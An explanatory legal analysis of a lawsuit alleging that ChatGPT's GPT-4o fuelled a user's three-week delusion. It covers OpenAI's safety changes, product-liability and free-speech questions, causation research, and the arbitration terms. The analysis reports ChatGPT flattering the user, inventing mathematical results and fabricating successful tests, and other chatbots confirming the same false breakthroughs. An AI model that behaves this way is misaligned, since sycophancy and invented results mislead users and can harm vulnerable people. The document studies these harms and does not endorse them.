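Tech Justice Law Project misstates one of these figures in its complaint. It says that about 560,000 users, or 0.07% of 800 million, show signs of "mania, psychosis or acute suicidal ideation". OpenAI's 0.07% covers only possible psychosis and mania, and the company counts suicidal planning separately. The 560,000 figure isn't in OpenAI's post. It comes from applying the percentage to a user total that Altman had announced earlier that month, as Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* did. The lawyers report the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning correctly, and with the same user total it does amount to more than a million people a week, as they conclude.

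These numbers are not direct evidence about cause. OpenAI notes that mental distress exists in every society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people who are already ill. But it does not estimate how many of them would show the same signs without ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether the 0.07% would include someone like Brooks, because OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and the people who have assessed Brooks disagree about which of these, if any, he had.

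### Safety changes and their critics

OpenAI began announcing changes in early August 2025, the week the *Times* published its investigation. One was a gentle reminder to take a break during long sessions. Vasan argued that chatbots should go further by interrupting excessively long conversations, suggesting sleep and reminding users that they are not talking to a superhuman intelligence. Her proposal would have suited Brooks better, because a reminder to rest doesn't correct a false belief about encryption.

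GPT-5 came out the same week. Later that month, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said the new model showed significant progress over GPT-4o on sycophancy and emotional reliance, and promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. OpenAI released the October update after working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers and rated ChatGPT's responses. It also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and revised its published rules for model behaviour to say more explicitly that a model should avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that might relate to mental distress.

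One test score in the table rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that another language model graded the answers. The August model's low score was therefore to be expected, and it does not mean that 73% of ordinary replies to distressed users were unsafe.

The comparison with GPT-4o matters more for Brooks because he used that model. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations, a real improvement, though about three-fifths as many remained. The clinicians also disagreed fairly often about what a good answer was, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

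OpenAI says its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations involving self-harm, but it gives no equivalent figure for delusions, the harm Brooks alleges. The addendum also reports that the October model did slightly worse on a test of short factual questions. Its hallucination rate, or how often it gave false answers, rose from 49% to 52%. That test is quite different from a three-week conversation about mathematics, but Brooks's trouble began when a chatbot invented results, and better handling of visible distress would not necessarily have stopped that.

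Adler criticizes how OpenAI uses its safety tools. He told Nolan that the company had classifiers capable of detecting over-validation, but "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". He also wanted OpenAI to staff its support teams properly, after seeing how they had handled Brooks's reports. The October post describes better training and testing at length but doesn't mention support staff.

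### The end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because many people objected. Altman wrote at the time that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on "was a mistake". In the same post, which Brooks's lawyers quote, he said if a user is fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that".

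On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time, and it did so on 13 February. It said this was because only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it did not present the decision as a response to the lawsuits. The withdrawal does not affect Brooks's claim for compensation, but it makes his request for a court order harder to win, because OpenAI can say it no longer offers the product he wants the court to fix. His lawyers would need to show that the current models pose a similar danger.

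### Whether a fix is an admission

A company may improve a product because it has learned something new or because better methods have become available, so these changes are not necessarily an admission of fault. Treating every repair as an admission would also give companies a reason to delay repairs. California's Evidence Code therefore bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence.

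In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. Brooks could therefore support his strict liability claims by showing a jury the later changes as evidence that a safer design was possible. Whether it was possible by May 2025 would remain in dispute. The rule also doesn't cover the April 2025 rollback of the sycophantic update, even for negligence claims, because OpenAI made that change before Brooks asked about pi.

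### No known answer to Brooks's complaint

OpenAI had not filed a statement of defence to Brooks's suit when Milton's profile appeared in March 2026, because on 3 February the Superior Court of California had paused all the coordinated cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over the cases. The bar covers demurrers, in which a defendant argues that a complaint fails in law even if the facts it alleges are true.

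No answer or demurrer to Brooks's complaint, or to the coordinated cases as a group, is publicly known to have been filed since then. Tech Justice Law's page on his case lists nothing after the February order, but such a page could easily omit a routine filing.

OpenAI has kept making its arguments in other cases. In September 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. That argument is harder to make against Brooks, because he was both the user and the person harmed, and could have been warned on his own screen.

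## The questions the court must decide, and the wider litigation

Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court had 33 suits against OpenAI before him by 1 December 2026, including Brooks's, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There is no publicly known master complaint, ruling on a demurrer, choice of test cases, trial date or settlement in the coordinated cases.

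The proceeding, JCCP 5431, began with 12 suits, which Judge Stephen Murphy joined and paused on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported coordination, according to the Superior Court of California's order, but the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. The bank's suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The Raines had reason to object, because OpenAI had already answered their complaint and they would lose their head start in a pause.

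Under coordination, one judge handles the evidence and motions the cases share, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim rather than joining a class action. This could save a lot of work. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the first eight cases alone would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

At a hearing in July, lawyers told Schulman that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August he approved four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Brooks therefore has less control over the timing of his case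 than if he were suing alone.

The proceedings may follow California's coordinated social media litigation, in which the plaintiffs put their shared allegations in a master complaint and their individual facts in short forms, and the defendants challenged the master complaint with a demurrer. If Schulman uses the same procedure, his first major ruling will probably cover dozens of people.

Federal judge Richard Seeborg may reach some of the same questions sooner in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which also arises from Soelberg's killing of his mother. OpenAI asked him to pause or dismiss the suit because of the similar state case. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). He decided only that the suit could go ahead in his court, not whether its claims were valid. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over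 murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* makes the ruling sound like a bigger defeat for OpenAI than it was.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they list the encouragement of delusions among the harms. These suits largely avoid Brooks's hardest problem, because a state can generally prove that marketing was deceptive without proving that ChatGPT made a particular person ill.

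### Is ChatGPT a product?

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Schulman agrees, Brooks will lose his two strict liability claims but could still pursue his negligence and UCL claims.

OpenAI can cite a line of cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which were safe to eat. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the ideas in the book were not a product. OpenAI could argue that false mathematics from ChatGPT is not a product either.

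Brooks answers that the defect is in how ChatGPT works, not in any single false idea. A similar argument succeeded at an early stage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the mother's product claims proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that Conway treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect came from its design.

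That reasoning suits some of Brooks's complaints better than others. The absence of any interruption in a 300-hour conversation is clearly a design issue. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because OpenAI trained the model to produce it but it reaches the user as words. It is also the strongest part of Brooks's case, so a judge who separates design from content too strictly could weaken the case considerably.

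The social media rulings differ. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California judge found Facebook more like a service than a product. Later that year, a federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and examined their features one at a time. Brooks has most reason to worry about Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims to continue. His lawyers can point out that ChatGPT wrote every reply Brooks received, whereas much of the material on social media comes from other users.

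None of these decisions binds Schulman. Conway is a federal trial judge who was applying Florida product law, and one California trial judge does not have to follow another. A published decision from a California appeal court would bind Schulman, and Murphy's order names the First Appellate District as the court that will review this proceeding. Congress could also change the law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would apply product liability law to AI systems, though a new law might not apply to events in May 2025.

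National Law Review raises a different difficulty. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced particular words, so it may be hard to connect a harmful reply to a design choice. This is a problem for some claims but less so for this one, because OpenAI explained in May 2025 how a training signal had made a whole model more flattering, although it could not explain each of ChatGPT's compliments.

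### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protects technology companies from being sued over harmful speech, and that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism.

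Conway left open whether the First Amendment applied, so Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case against Character.AI, overstated the ruling when it summarised it as "The First Amendment does not apply here". No higher court has reviewed her reasoning, because she later refused to let Character.AI appeal immediately and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

OpenAI may do better than Character.AI did with the argument that a chatbot's output is speech. People read ChatGPT's replies for their ideas, and it seems odd to call a paragraph about number theory speech when a professor writes it but not when a model does. But winning that point would not end the case, because the First Amendment allows liability for some speech, such as fraud.

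The defence is probably strongest against the court order Brooks wants. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, which makes an order prohibiting ChatGPT from giving false advice hard to defend. An order to interrupt very long sessions would be much easier to defend because it would apply regardless of topic.

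The same dispute has arisen in a federal suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack argues that the First Amendment does not excuse OpenAI's conduct. A ruling there would concern ChatGPT itself, but it might not help much in deciding Brooks's case, because helping someone plan a shooting is very different from praising bad mathematics.

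Section 230 looks like a weaker defence. This federal statute shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, so it protects Facebook when a user posts something defamatory. OpenAI would have to argue that ChatGPT's replies came from someone else, either the people whose writing it learned from or Brooks himself. But ChatGPT wrote most of the conversation, named the theory and made up the successful tests. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

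### Did ChatGPT cause the delusion?

In their petition for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers assert that chatbots like ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The sources in their footnotes do not come close to proving this. One is a pilot study of chatbots intended to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients. Another is a 2021 review of brain-imaging research on schizophrenia, published before ChatGPT existed.

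Most of the better evidence concerns whether a chatbot can worsen a delusion. It is much less certain whether a chatbot can start one in a healthy person.

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant clinical report, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief, but she was also taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots. Her doctors therefore could not isolate the chatbot's effect. Brooks's experts will have the same trouble with his cannabis use and lack of sleep, although the chats may have caused the lack of sleep.

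Larger studies have other weaknesses. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most commonly through delusions. The study can't show how often such harm happens, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The patients were also already ill, so it is weak evidence about people like Brooks. Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Their analysis helps show how these conversations develop, but it had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm.

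Randomised experiments are better at establishing cause. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people discuss political topics with chatbots in three experiments involving 3,285 participants. A short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Flattery from a chatbot can therefore change what ordinary people believe, but becoming surer about gun control is a much smaller change than coming to believe you have broken the world's encryption. No ethics board would approve an experiment that tried to produce that belief.

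*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) simulated a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and a chatbot that chooses its replies to agree with that user. Even this perfectly rational user could become confident of something false. This still happened when the chatbot could make only true statements, because it could choose which truths to mention, and when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The result supports Brooks's claim that a person does not need to be ill to be drawn in, although it comes from a mathematical model rather than from real users. It also weakens his claim that a warning would have protected him.

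Brooks has to show only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, so proof that it made a small delusion much worse could be enough. In California, his experts must also satisfy the judge that their opinions have a sound basis (*Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, 2012).

The timing is probably Brooks's best evidence. His belief grew along with ChatGPT's praise and ended on 24 May, once Gemini contradicted it and ChatGPT stopped supporting it. But OpenAI could also use that ending, because psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a fixed belief held despite contrary evidence. A belief that ends after half an hour of contrary evidence sounds more like a mistake, which would undercut the label "AI-related delusional disorder". Still, a mistake that a product reinforced for three weeks can harm someone.

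### What other chatbots did

OpenAI can point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 also confirmed Brooks's breakthroughs in the *Times* test, and argue that it was no more careless than its competitors.

In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that evidence of what other manufacturers do can be relevant in a strict liability design case, but that following industry practice is not a complete defence. The same is broadly true of negligence, because a whole industry can be careless.

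In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about 37% of the turns that called for one, and offered none in 51 of the 128 conversations. Performance varied widely between models. If some developers' models were noticeably safer at the time, it is harder for OpenAI to say that nothing better was possible. The study came out in September, though, and a scripted user cannot react to the chatbot as Brooks did.

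The *Times* test also began after the conversation had gone wrong. It shows that other models failed to set it right, but not whether they would have led Brooks from pi to encryption. A better experiment would start from his first question and run GPT-4o and its competitors many times, with a simulated Brooks responding to each. OpenAI could make this possible by giving the plaintiffs' experts access to the May 2025 version of the model, which outsiders can't reconstruct from the chat logs.

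### OpenAI's terms of use

OpenAI's terms require most users outside Europe to settle disputes through private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days. They also limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Brooks bought his subscription during the episode, so his limit would probably be close to $100.

The arbitration clause is the more serious threat. American courts usually enforce such clauses against adults who agreed to them, and Brooks cannot cancel the contract on the ground that he was a child, as a teenage user might. He does have some possible answers:

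- In *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a company can lose its right to arbitrate by choosing to litigate, even if the delay did not hurt the other side. OpenAI's support for coordination might count, but the early pause makes this uncertain.
- In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the same court held that a contract cannot stop a consumer from seeking, in any forum, an order that protects the general public. This could save his request for changes to ChatGPT, but not his claim for damages.
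- Ontario restricts compulsory arbitration in consumer contracts, though OpenAI's terms choose California law and a California judge might not apply Ontario's.

OpenAI is not publicly known to have tried to move Brooks's case to arbitration. A federal judge refused to let Microsoft force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, but that was an antitrust case against a different company.

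The $100 limit looks much weaker. California courts have long refused to let manufacturers use contract terms to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. The limit is most likely to hold against a claim of ordinary negligence, which Brooks would need most if the court decided that ChatGPT is a service.

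### How Brooks differs from the bereaved families

The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that there were no "appreciable differences" among the first eight cases beyond a few they listed, such as the deaths and the users' ages. Their own summaries of the eight cases show another difference, as only Brooks's mentions neither a death nor suicidal thoughts.

In some ways this makes his case easier. He can testify about what he believed and why, which a family can only infer from messages. He also has the full logs and reports no earlier mental illness. But he will have to face cross-examination, including about the cannabis and his brother's warning.

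Brooks is no longer unusual among the plaintiffs in having survived. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that ChatGPT manipulated them for several months and caused psychosis. Both are recovering. If Schulman wants a test case about delusions, Brooks's logs are a good reason to choose his, but Hill and Works may have more serious injuries to show a jury.

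The kind of harm Brooks suffered could be a bigger obstacle than any of this. California generally does not allow people to recover financial losses through negligence or strict liability unless they also suffered physical injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby. OpenAI could raise the same objection to Brooks's claims for lost income and damaged reputation.

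Brooks has a stronger claim for emotional harm. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), the court allowed a man to sue for serious emotional distress, without physical injury, after a hospital wrongly diagnosed his wife with syphilis. Later decisions have limited that rule to cases where the defendant owed the plaintiff a particular duty. Brooks would have to persuade Schulman either that a chatbot company owes its users such a duty or that three weeks of missed meals and lost sleep amount to a physical injury.
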